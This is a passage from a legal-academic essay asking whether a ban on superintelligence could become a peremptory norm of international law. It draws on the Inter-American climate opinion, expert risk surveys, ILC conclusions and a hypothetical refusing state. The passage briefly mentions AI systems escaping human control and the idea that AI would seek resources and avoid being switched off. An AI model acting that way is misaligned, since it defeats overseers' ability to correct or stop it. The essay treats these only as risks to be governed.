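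Hernández López also argued that environmental law works by balancing. Governments assess a project's impact and permit some damage when legitimate aims justify it, whereas the bans on torture and genocide are absolute. This objection is weaker than the others, because peremptory norms can have conditions, as the exception for self-defence shows, and a rule confined to irreversible damage on a planetary scale might leave very little to balance. Her evidence about what states accept is much harder to answer, because the majority's argument from effectiveness does not depend on that evidence.

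### Criticism and use since the opinion

Leriche (2026), in *L'avis de la Cour interaméricaine des droits de l'homme*, accepts that the danger is grave but denies that gravity alone can create a peremptory norm. He looked at what governments told the ICJ as it prepared its own climate opinion and found that very few supported peremptory status for environmental principles. Burkina Faso and Panama did, while Canada openly opposed it.

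Gehring has a longer list of supporters, which includes Vanuatu, Kiribati, Ghana and El Salvador, though El Salvador only asked the ICJ whether the right to a healthy environment was evolving into a peremptory norm. He argues that the states' geographic spread points to an emerging broad representation of the kind jus cogens requires. But his list has fewer than ten countries, even counting Barbados and Saint Lucia, which only cited the La Oroya judgment with approval. At least 96 states spoke at the ICJ's hearings, according to Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke (2025) in *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions*, so the states he lists may be varied, but they make up only about a tenth of the participants rather than a very large majority.

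Gehring also suggests that the requirement of acceptance should be read "more dynamically" when human life faces an existential threat. This milder form of the survival argument keeps the requirement but lowers it as the stakes rise. Leriche asks whether a legitimate aim can justify identifying a norm imprecisely, and concludes that the court's reasoning rests mainly on moral and ethical considerations.

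Requiring less evidence of acceptance when the danger is graver also raises a practical problem. A graver danger usually calls for a more burdensome rule, which governments will resist harder. Judges would therefore be declaring peremptory norms where states were least likely to obey them.

Cerqueira criticises the inference. The ILC's list consists mostly of bans on particular conduct, such as torture and slavery. Those bans are peremptory, but it does not follow that every right a torturer violates is also peremptory, let alone that everything people need to enjoy those rights is.

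The inference would also make too many norms peremptory. People need food, clean water and peace to enjoy almost any right, so by this reasoning, conduct that seriously endangered any of these would breach a peremptory norm. Nuclear war would destroy the conditions for human rights faster than climate change would, so a ban on nuclear weapons would be peremptory too. Yet the ICJ could not find even an ordinary customary ban on using them.

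Cerqueira thinks the majority confused peremptory norms with obligations *erga omnes*. Hernández López drew this distinction in her dissent and was willing to treat the duty to prevent irreversible damage as *erga omnes*. A few weeks after the Inter-American opinion came out, the ICJ likewise called the climate duties *erga omnes* without mentioning jus cogens. Pezzano (2026) finds an apparent confusion between the two categories in the ICJ's own advisory opinions.

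The opinion may still gain influence. Many Latin American states hold that their authorities must follow the Inter-American Court's reading of the American Convention on Human Rights, including in its advisory opinions. Hunter and colleagues compare this to following the highest court's reading of a country's constitution. They also report that, as of August 2026, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights had not yet answered a similar request about climate change, which the Pan African Lawyers Union submitted in May 2025. If the African judges endorsed the peremptory norm, the Inter-American Court would no longer be alone in doing so. *From Awas Tingni to Advisory Opinion 32/25* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) counts the norm among the "structural shifts in international environmental law".

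It may also have no lasting effect. Cerqueira recalls that in *La Cantuta v. Peru* (2006), the Inter-American Court declared the duty to investigate crimes against humanity to be jus cogens. No other international court has gone that far, and the Inter-American Court has since avoided repeating the claim. He thinks the same could happen to the climate norm. A further limit for AI is that the United States has signed but never ratified the American Convention, and China is outside the Inter-American system.

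### The ILC's "massive pollution"

The ILC put environmental destruction beside genocide and aggression before the Inter-American majority did. Its 1976 reference to massive pollution came in draft article 19 of its rules on state responsibility for wrongful acts. The article separated ordinary wrongs from "international crimes" that a state could commit. Besides massive pollution, its examples of these crimes were aggression, colonial domination by force, slavery, genocide and apartheid.

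Under the definition in draft article 19, an obligation had to be essential to the fundamental interests of the international community, and the community as a whole had to recognise its breach as a crime. Even at its most adventurous, the ILC did not let the importance of an interest take the place of that recognition.

Several governments, including France, Britain and the United States, disliked the idea that a state could be a criminal. The ILC eventually abandoned it, and its final articles of 2001 refer instead to serious breaches of peremptory norms. The examples in the 2001 commentary do not include pollution, which was dropped without states ever having to vote on whether they accepted it.

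### Do experts agree about the danger from AI?

The Inter-American norm protects the ecosystem, so it would not directly cover most AI catastrophes. An AI system might kill every human being without harming the forests or oceans. A lawyer would have to extend the majority's reasoning to this new danger.

In one respect, the reasoning fits AI better than climate change. If human rights depend on there being humans, extinction is the clearest threat to them. The AI prohibition is meant to prevent human extinction, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does not predict that warming will kill everyone.

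The scientific evidence on AI is much weaker, however. The Inter-American Court relied mainly on the IPCC's reports because of their rigour and "representative character", which states widely recognise. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, so they cannot easily dispute the findings in court. Gehring quotes the majority's claim that growing scientific knowledge had led states to a consensus on existential risks. Neither scientists nor states have reached such a consensus on AI.

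The nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio. It covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the report concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. Developers have since released considerably more capable models, so the judgement about existing systems needs updating. Governments nominated advisers to the project but did not approve the text line by line.

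Surveys show the same disagreement. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

These figures should be treated with caution. When Grace and colleagues asked another group about the same outcome arising specifically from human inability to control AI, the median answer was higher, at 10%. An outcome cannot be more likely to happen from one cause than from any cause, so many of the answers were probably rough impressions. Only a minority of the researchers they contacted replied, and experts in building AI have no track record of forecasting extinction.

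People with a record of accurate forecasting were less worried. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median specialist in AI risk gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", chosen for past accuracy on questions about politics and economics, gave 0.38%. The two groups discussed the question for months but barely changed their estimates. The tournament preceded the release of ChatGPT, and AI progress since then has been faster than many participants expected, so a new tournament might produce different estimates.

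In a 2025 study, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to fall into two camps, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Many of the least worried knew little about the arguments. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

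Some sceptics know the arguments very well. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2024, Hinton said AI had a 10 to 20% chance of leading to human extinction within thirty years. LeCun dismissed such fears as nonsense the same year. He expects engineers to build systems that pursue human goals within firm limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people will have time to control it. They worry that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few hands and make society less resilient.

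This disagreement does not refute the claim that some AI development carries a serious risk. A 5% chance that everyone dies can be serious, as can a much smaller one, and precautions do not require experts to be unanimous. Few governments would license a chemical plant if half of all chemists thought it had a 5% chance of poisoning the whole country.

A government would want to know which AI development to prohibit, and the surveys do not help much with that. Their questions are about future AI in general, not about a particular training run, number of operations or type of system. Two people who both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 5% may each think that nearly all of the danger comes from one kind of project, but have different kinds in mind. The survival argument needs a rule that separates prohibited development from the rest, and the current evidence supports concern much better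 than it supports any particular rule.

Governments have acknowledged part of the danger. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction and called for cooperation rather than a ban. It would still help a lawyer show that states regard the danger as real.

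The majority in the climate opinion also had to show that the prohibition was necessary because nothing else could guarantee the rights at stake. Opponents of an AI ban could point to licensing, independent testing or limits on what systems may do, and supporters would have to show that these measures would fail. Supporters may be right, at least for systems that nobody knows how to control, but the importance of survival does not by itself prove that a ban is the only way to protect it.

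### Whose survival, and who speaks for it?

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A government that believes this may say that its own people's survival depends on keeping up. If survival can override the need for consent, such a government will ask why survival should not also override a ban. In 1996 the ICJ left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

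Humanity's survival includes the survival of every nation, so a state cannot save its people through an AI project that is certain to kill everyone. But real choices would involve probabilities. Officials might put the chance of conquest by a rival at 30% and the chance that their own AI project would kill everyone at 1%. Most people would think the government wrong to expose eight billion people to that 1% without asking them. That objection relies on a principle about imposing risks on others, which an interest in survival does not provide by itself.

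Humanity's interest in survival might even favour building advanced AI. Suppose advanced AI could detect engineered viruses early and design vaccines within days. A ban would then remove the danger from AI but leave the danger from engineered viruses in place. Someone who thought the viruses were the larger danger could use the same argument from survival to conclude that a peremptory norm obliges states to *develop* AI. That conclusion would be strange, but the form of the argument allows it.

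AI might also save individual lives. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could prevent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in sixteen months. If superintelligence ended most disease and ageing, a two-year delay might lead to more deaths than a 1% risk of extinction.

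The comparison has a serious weakness, because surgeons ask the patient first. Billions of people have never agreed to the operation, and some would refuse. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, and it assumes that waiting would not make the technology safer. If two years of research cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%, the delay would prevent far more deaths than it caused.

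Peremptory norms do not normally let a government justify a violation by its expected benefits. A government may not torture a prisoner even if it expects to save many lives by doing so. Supporters of an AI ban may want this firmness because it would stop governments from persuading themselves that a gamble is justified. It is also a reason for states to be careful about granting peremptory status. A decent government loses little by giving up torture, but a full ban on superintelligence might rule out cures that nobody could obtain in another way.

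Humanity cannot settle these questions in its own name, because it is not a legal person. The Inter-American opinion illustrates the problem, because the judges recognised a right to a healthy climate with a collective side and had to say who holds it. Leriche notes that the English text gives the right to "the groups" of people who share the interest, while the authoritative Spanish text seems to give it to all those people as a whole, which could mean humanity. Leriche finds too little in the opinion to conclude that the judges had made humanity a subject of international law.

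Courts can let someone speak for people who do not yet exist. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of their own generation and generations yet unborn. It could do so because everyone agreed that the children were asking to keep the forests. With AI, one advocate could tell a court that future people want to exist, and another that they want the medicines a ban would deny them, but neither could check what future people want.

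Under Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory, governments already hold their powers in trust for people, so each could claim to speak for humanity. These 193 trustees would disagree, and one way for them to reach a common decision is to require acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states. This protects future people badly because they can't vote in today's elections, but they also can't hold accountable a judge or campaigner who claims to speak for them.

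## What would peremptory status change for a state that refused?

Suppose an imaginary country, Ruritania, has a state AI laboratory and a large private developer. It has objected to the full ban on superintelligence since other governments first proposed it, and it never signed the treaty that 170 states joined. Its delegates tell the UN every year that no such rule binds Ruritania, and it keeps trying to build superintelligence.

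If the ban exists only in the treaty, Ruritania may lawfully keep developing the banned AI, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it. Other governments may refuse to sell Ruritania chips, but they cannot accuse it of breaking the treaty.

If the ban has also become custom, it binds other outsiders but not Ruritania, whose years of protest make it a persistent objector.

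A persistent objector would lose its exemption from the ban if states as a whole accepted the ban as jus cogens. Under the International Law Commission's draft conclusion 14(3), the persistent objector rule does not apply to peremptory norms. A state that developed the prohibited AI would then be breaking international law, however often it had objected to the ban.

### Can other states' acceptance bind a state that refuses?

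The ILC derives conclusion 14(3) from two features of peremptory norms: they apply to all states, and they rank above other rules. This is close to circular, because Ruritania denies that a norm it rejects applies to all states. Tladi recounts in *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms* that a minority of ILC members opposed including these features, partly because they thought state practice did not support them.

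The commentary better explains how the exemption ends. A persistent objection keeps a custom from applying to the objector but does not stop it from forming. When states as a whole later accept the custom as peremptory, the effect of the objection "falls away". Objections still matter before then, so Ruritania should look for allies early. If several states objected persistently, the custom might form without ever gaining the very large and representative majority that peremptory status requires.

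Most of the governments the ILC quotes on this point agree with it, including Chile, Mexico, Slovenia, South Africa and the Nordic countries. In 2013 Iran's delegate also said that the persistent objector had no place in the formation of jus cogens. By October 2022 Iran had changed its position. According to the UN record, its delegate argued that if no state can escape a norm by objecting, every state must have accepted it, which contradicts the ILC's view that a large majority is enough. At the same meeting, Greece welcomed the ILC's position as well founded.

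Iran's inference does not follow, since a law passed by parliament binds even the members who voted against it. But a parliament gets its authority from a constitution, and no constitution lets 170 states legislate for another state that refuses. Scholars have puzzled over how jus cogens norms, which states create by accepting them, can bind states that refuse. Tladi calls obligations without consent "nothing short of revolutionary" in international law, and adds that the ILC's job was to describe the law, not to settle theoretical debates.

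One answer is that international law has never rested entirely on each state's consent. When South Sudan became independent in 2011, existing customary law bound it from the first day, although it had no part in making that law. States developed the exemption for persistent objectors, so they can also limit it. The ILC restated the exemption in 2018 but expressly left open how peremptory norms would affect it.

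Ruritania could reply that it objects to that limit too, and it could go on to object to every rule about how states make rules. Lawyers have to end the argument somewhere, and in practice they have accepted the view of nearly all other states. In the case of Michael Domingues, the United States argued that it had persistently objected to the ban on executing people for crimes they committed as minors. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights answered that peremptory norms bind all states "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence". South Africa defended apartheid for decades, and other governments did not accept that this gave it a right to continue.

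### Joint projects, promises and reservations

Ruritania might want a partner. Its neighbour Freedonia has not joined the treaty either, but has never objected to the ban. If the ban were ordinary custom, Freedonia would break its duties to other states by helping to build superintelligence, but its agreement with Ruritania would still be valid. Peremptory status would change that, and would affect several other legal tools that Ruritania might use under conclusions 10 to 16:

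| What Ruritania does | Effect of a peremptory ban |
|---|---|
| Signs a new treaty with Freedonia to build superintelligence | The whole treaty is void, even its harmless chapters |
| Relies on an older science treaty with a chapter on a joint superintelligence laboratory | The chapter ends, and the rest survives if it can stand alone, the chapter was not essential to the bargain, and continuing would not be unjust |
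| Joins the AI treaty with a reservation exempting its own laboratory | The ban still binds it |
| Publicly promises an ally a share of the finished system | The promise creates no obligation |
| Persuades a regional organisation to order its members to fund the laboratory | The order does not bind them, to the extent that it conflicts with the ban |

The law treats the older treaty more leniently because it was lawful when the two countries signed it. Ruritania could keep the buildings and chips it had acquired under that treaty, but could not keep using them to develop superintelligence. Both countries would have to undo, as far as possible, the consequences of what they had done under the new treaty, which would presumably include deleting any half-trained model.

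The row about organisations also covers binding decisions of the UN Security Council, at least in the ILC's view. The ILC thought it highly unlikely that the Council would ever order something that conflicts with a peremptory norm. According to the United Nations, China's delegate still objected that this reading could weaken obligations under the UN Charter and that nobody had settled who would decide whether a conflict existed.

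Voiding a treaty does not stop two governments willing to ignore the law, but it matters when one of them wants to leave. If Freedonia elected a new government that feared superintelligence, it could leave the joint laboratory without owing Ruritania anything. A third country that had promised by treaty to supply the laboratory with chips could stop deliveries on the same ground.

The ILC recommends a procedure for such disputes. A government that thinks a treaty is void should notify the other states concerned in writing, then normally wait at least three months for objections. If one objects, the states should try to settle the matter peacefully. If they haven't settled it within a year, and the objecting state offers to go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or another body that can give a binding decision, the first government should wait for the ruling. Jordan's delegate called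 this impractical. It might also be too slow for AI, because a laboratory could finish training a system within that year.

### Building superintelligence to survive

Ruritania might admit that it is breaking the ban but claim that it has no choice, because a hostile neighbour will conquer it unless it builds superintelligence first. This is a plea of necessity, one of six circumstances that can excuse a state's breach of its obligations under the law of state responsibility. Under conclusion 18, none of the six can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm.

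Arbitration tribunals have treated this as a real difference. In 2015 one ruled that Zimbabwe could not plead necessity to excuse racial discrimination in taking farms. In 2005 another tribunal was willing to hear Argentina's plea that an economic crisis had forced it to break its promises to a gas company, because no peremptory norm was at stake. (It went on to reject the plea.)

Peremptory status would prevent Ruritania from pleading necessity, but this would probably matter less than it seems to. Even for an ordinary obligation, a state that pleads necessity must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously harm an essential interest of other states or of the international community. Ruritania would struggle to show that a project that might kill everyone meets that condition. Other governments would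 probably defeat the plea even without peremptory status, though peremptory status would spare them an argument about how desperate Ruritania's situation was.

The case is harder if the neighbour is also breaking the ban. States may normally answer one breach with a limited breach of their own, called a countermeasure, to make the wrongdoer stop, but they may not break a peremptory norm to do so. As the ILC points out, a genocide cannot justify a counter-genocide. Ruritania would therefore have to keep its own laboratory closed while its neighbour kept developing the banned AI, and rely on other countries to stop the neighbour. A government could reasonably fear that they would not, and would then find this very hard to accept.

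Ruritania could not excuse a breach, so it would do better to deny the breach by disputing that its system was superintelligence or that the risk was serious. Conclusion 18 does not prevent either argument. The outcome of a lawsuit would therefore depend on definitions and evidence.

### When a company does the building

International law does not automatically hold a state responsible for what companies on its territory do. It attributes a company's conduct to the state if, for example, the company exercises governmental powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ set a high standard for control in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but the court did not attribute their atrocities to the United States because it had not directed or enforced those acts.

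Suppose Ruritania's defence ministry pays half the cost of a private training run but lets the company decide what to train. Under the Nicaragua standard, the run is probably not Ruritania's act. It would be if the ministry ordered and supervised it. A state can also become responsible afterwards. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the ICJ found that at first they had not acted for the Iranian state. Their acts became Iran's once its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Ruritania could likewise become responsible if its president declared a company's finished system a national asset and kept it running.

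Even before that, Iran was responsible for its own failure to protect the embassy. This kind of responsibility is more useful for an AI ban. The full ban covers a government that lets a company do the work, and the risk rule does too if the government knows of the danger. A complaining state would therefore have to prove that Ruritania allowed the work or failed to stop it, but not that the company acted for the government.

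This route may not lead to compensation, as Bosnia's case against Serbia shows. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed in its duty to prevent it. The court awarded no compensation because nobody had shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had met its duty. Ruritania might likewise argue that its company would have moved abroad anyway. That argument would not excuse its failure to act, but it could reduce what Ruritania owed afterwards.

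If states accepted only the ban on a state's own projects as peremptory, and left the duty to control companies as ordinary custom, Ruritania could easily avoid the ban by selling its laboratory to private owners, giving them no instructions, and claiming its old exemption from that duty.

### What other states could demand and would have to do

States owe peremptory duties to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*), so under conclusion 17 Kenya could demand that Ruritania stop its programme and promise not to restart it. Kenya could also demand reparation for the victims, but not for itself unless it had been injured. Before a disaster there might be nothing to repair, so the demand to stop matters most.

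Conclusion 19 goes further for serious breaches, which it defines as a "gross or systematic failure" to meet the obligation. Funding a superintelligence programme for years would be a serious breach, though a regulator's failure to notice one small training run would hardly qualify as one. All other states would then have to cooperate through lawful means to end the breach, and could not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it.

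In 2001 the ILC doubted whether the duty to cooperate was part of customary law. By 2022 it thought international law recognised the duty, and the Nordic countries agreed. The ILC's main evidence included two ICJ advisory opinions, on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory and on Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius. Neither opinion expressly mentions peremptory norms. According to the United Nations, El Salvador's delegate warned against giving such opinions too much weight on this question, since they are not binding.

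The duty also does not specify whether Kenya must impose sanctions, vote for a resolution or send inspectors. The ILC prefers states to act through the UN, but also allows smaller groups to act together. If an international organisation can choose whether to act, its members should try to get it to act against the breach.

The duty not to recognise an unlawful situation is clearer, but it is easier to apply to territory than to software. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq seized aircraft from Kuwait Airways and gave them to its own state airline. In 2002 Britain's highest court refused to give the seizure any legal effect. A foreign court might similarly refuse to enforce a Ruritanian decree that gave a company exclusive rights over a forbidden system. Governments also could not lawfully help Ruritania keep the system running, for example by hosting it in their data centres. Selling Ruritania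 chips for the original training run would raise a separate question, because conclusion 19 covers help in maintaining the result of a breach, and other rules cover help in committing it.

Suppose Ruritania's system designed an effective cancer drug. Governments could argue that they may buy it without accepting the system as lawful, by analogy with the ICJ's 1971 opinion on Namibia. The Court held that states had to treat South Africa's presence there as illegal, but should still recognise births, deaths and marriages registered there, so that Namibians did not suffer. But if drug sales paid for the next training run, it would be hard to deny that the buyers were helping Ruritania continue development.

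### Courts and the use of force

Peremptory status would not by itself let Kenya take Ruritania to the ICJ. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over killings and other atrocities in eastern Congo. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that excluded the ICJ's jurisdiction. The court dismissed the case in 2006 by fifteen votes to two. It accepted that the ban on genocide was peremptory but held that this alone could not give it jurisdiction, which always depends on the consent of the states involved.

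A norm can therefore bind Ruritania without its consent, but no court can judge Ruritania unless it has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Ruritania might have done so in advance, by accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction generally or in another treaty that covers the dispute. Otherwise the General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion, as it did about Israel's West Bank wall and the Chagos Islands despite Israeli and British objections. The opinion would not bind Ruritania, but would make it harder for Ruritania's partners to claim that the law was unclear.

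Peremptory status would not remove a refusing state's immunity in foreign national courts. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for Nazi war crimes, because states are normally immune from one another's courts. Italy had argued that peremptory norms override immunity. The ICJ found no conflict between them, since immunity concerns which court may hear a claim and not whether the conduct was lawful.

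Peremptory status does not authorise anyone to attack Ruritania either. Conclusion 19 allows only lawful means, and the ILC explains that the breach of a peremptory norm does not justify breaking other rules. The UN Security Council could authorise force against Ruritania's data centres if it found a threat to peace, but it could do that without a peremptory norm. Any of its five permanent members could veto the decision.

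Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981 is a useful precedent because most governments treated the country that destroyed the dangerous facility as the one in breach. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, because Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs that threatened Israel's existence. The General Assembly condemned the attack as a "premeditated and unprecedented act of aggression" and called on states to stop supplying Israel with arms it could use for such attacks. The ILC lists that resolution among examples of states cooperating against breaches of peremptory norms.

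### The MIRI draft's measures against outsiders

Scher and colleagues think a halt to AI development has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, perhaps encouraged by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

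For countries that still refuse, the draft relies on export controls on AI chips and the materials and equipment for making them, followed by sanctions and visa bans. Most of this would be lawful against Ruritania even without a peremptory norm. No general rule obliges a country to sell chips or issue visas, though a particular trade treaty might. Lawyers disagree about whether states not specially injured by a breach may also suspend obligations they owe to the violator, for instance by freezing its central bank's reserves. Several governments froze Russia's in 2022. A peremptory ban would strengthen the legal case for such measures against Ruritania but would not settle whether they are lawful.

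If pressure fails, the draft provides for "Protective Actions" to disrupt superintelligence development, including in countries outside the agreement. These range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on the facilities. Under the draft, they are a last resort, and parties may not use them to gain territory or change a government. The draft justifies them as self-defence, on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone and might leave no time to respond once it existed.

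A strike on Ruritania would still conflict with existing law, because a training run is not the armed attack that self-defence requires. Many lawyers extend self-defence to an attack that is about to happen, but Ruritania's developers do not intend one. A state could reply that waiting may be fatal, which is a serious argument if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe. Israel made a similar argument for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the General Assembly rejected it.

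The parties could agree not to treat such strikes on one another as aggression. A state can consent to foreign forces on its own territory, and members of the African Union have given the Union a right to intervene in their countries in cases such as genocide. But under Article 34, the parties could not consent on Ruritania's behalf. If the draft authorised aggression against outsiders, the whole treaty could be void, because the ban on aggression is already peremptory and under conclusion 11 the parties could not save the other provisions. A court would probably avoid this result by reading the clause to allow only force that the Charter permits, as conclusion 20 recommends. The clause would then authorise very little that states could not already do.

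Only some protective actions would be aggression. The General Assembly's 1974 list of acts of aggression includes bombing another country's territory. Secretly corrupting a training run, however, might violate Ruritania's sovereignty without amounting to armed force.

Making the AI ban peremptory would put it on the same level as the ban on aggression, but that would not change this. According to the United Nations, Hungary's delegate complained that the ILC had given no guidance on conflicts between two peremptory norms. These two norms would not truly conflict, since a government can obey both by not building superintelligence and not attacking other states. The duty to help end Ruritania's breach is limited to lawful means, so it could never require an unlawful attack.

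### How much practical difference has jus cogens made?

Lawyers have often described jus cogens as a doctrine that goes unused. De Wet (2019) finds in *Entrenching international values through positive law* that governments rarely invoke it and that its effect has been mostly moral. In her view, it has not helped resolve conflicts between legal rules because the content of peremptory norms is "either very narrow or very vague". The 2012 ruling on Germany's immunity supports her view, since the victims could not sue even though the ban on the crimes committed against them was peremptory.

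States also seldom need the rule that voids treaties, because governments do not usually sign treaties to commit genocide or torture. They are more likely to sign one to develop AI together, since they often sign research agreements. States might therefore use the rule more against an AI programme than they have against atrocities.

The evidence of an effect is better inside countries. In Switzerland, 100,000 voters can force a referendum on changing the constitution, but parliament must invalidate a proposal that breaches peremptory norms. In 1996 it stopped a proposal that would have sent some asylum seekers back to countries where they faced persecution. In 2005 Argentina's Supreme Court struck down amnesty laws that protected officials of the former dictatorship, and cited the peremptory ban on crimes against humanity. The same year Britain's highest court ruled that judges could not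 admit evidence obtained by torture abroad, and referred to the duty of states to cooperate against serious breaches. These rulings had practical consequences for the people involved, but human rights treaties and national law also supported the rulings.

Judges and officials in those countries were willing to apply the norm. Ruritania's judges and officials would probably follow their own government, so a peremptory ban might affect its partners more than Ruritania itself. A Freedonian court could block a subsidy for the joint laboratory, or a bank's lawyers could advise against lending to it. Engineers might also hesitate to work on a project that most of the world classed with slavery and torture. This stigma is what remains of jus cogens on de Wet's account, and it could matter to a company that needs foreign staff and customers.

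The record on sanctions is mixed. The Security Council imposed a binding arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, and no other UN member recognised the nominally independent homelands that its government created for black South Africans. The pressure helped isolate the country, but apartheid lasted until the 1990s. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore its aggression, but most of them did not impose sanctions. If jus cogens strongly coordinated governments, more of them would probably have imposed sanctions in so clear a case.

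AI sanctions might need fewer participants because only a handful of countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A small coalition could seriously damage Ruritania's programme whether or not the ban was peremptory. Peremptory status would mainly give a reluctant supplier a public reason to join, and Ruritania's friends a reason not to resell chips to it.

The same stigma could help a powerful country justify coercion. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. They relied on older Security Council resolutions and disregarded UN inspectors' failure to find stockpiles, which turned out not to exist. A government that wanted to cripple a rival's technology industry could similarly accuse it of secretly building superintelligence. The accusation would be hard to disprove, because a data centre can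 train a medical model one month and something much more dangerous the next.

A vague norm would be easier to abuse. Under the risk rule, an accuser could cite its own scientists' estimate of the danger, and the accused state might be unable to prove that the risk was small even if it opened its laboratories. Hungary's delegate warned that broad readings of peremptory norms could weaken jus cogens itself, and Jordan's delegate valued the ILC's list partly as a guard against abuse. Other states are unlikely to bomb a data centre in the United States or China, so smaller countries would have most to fear from a false accusation, even if they had supported the ban.
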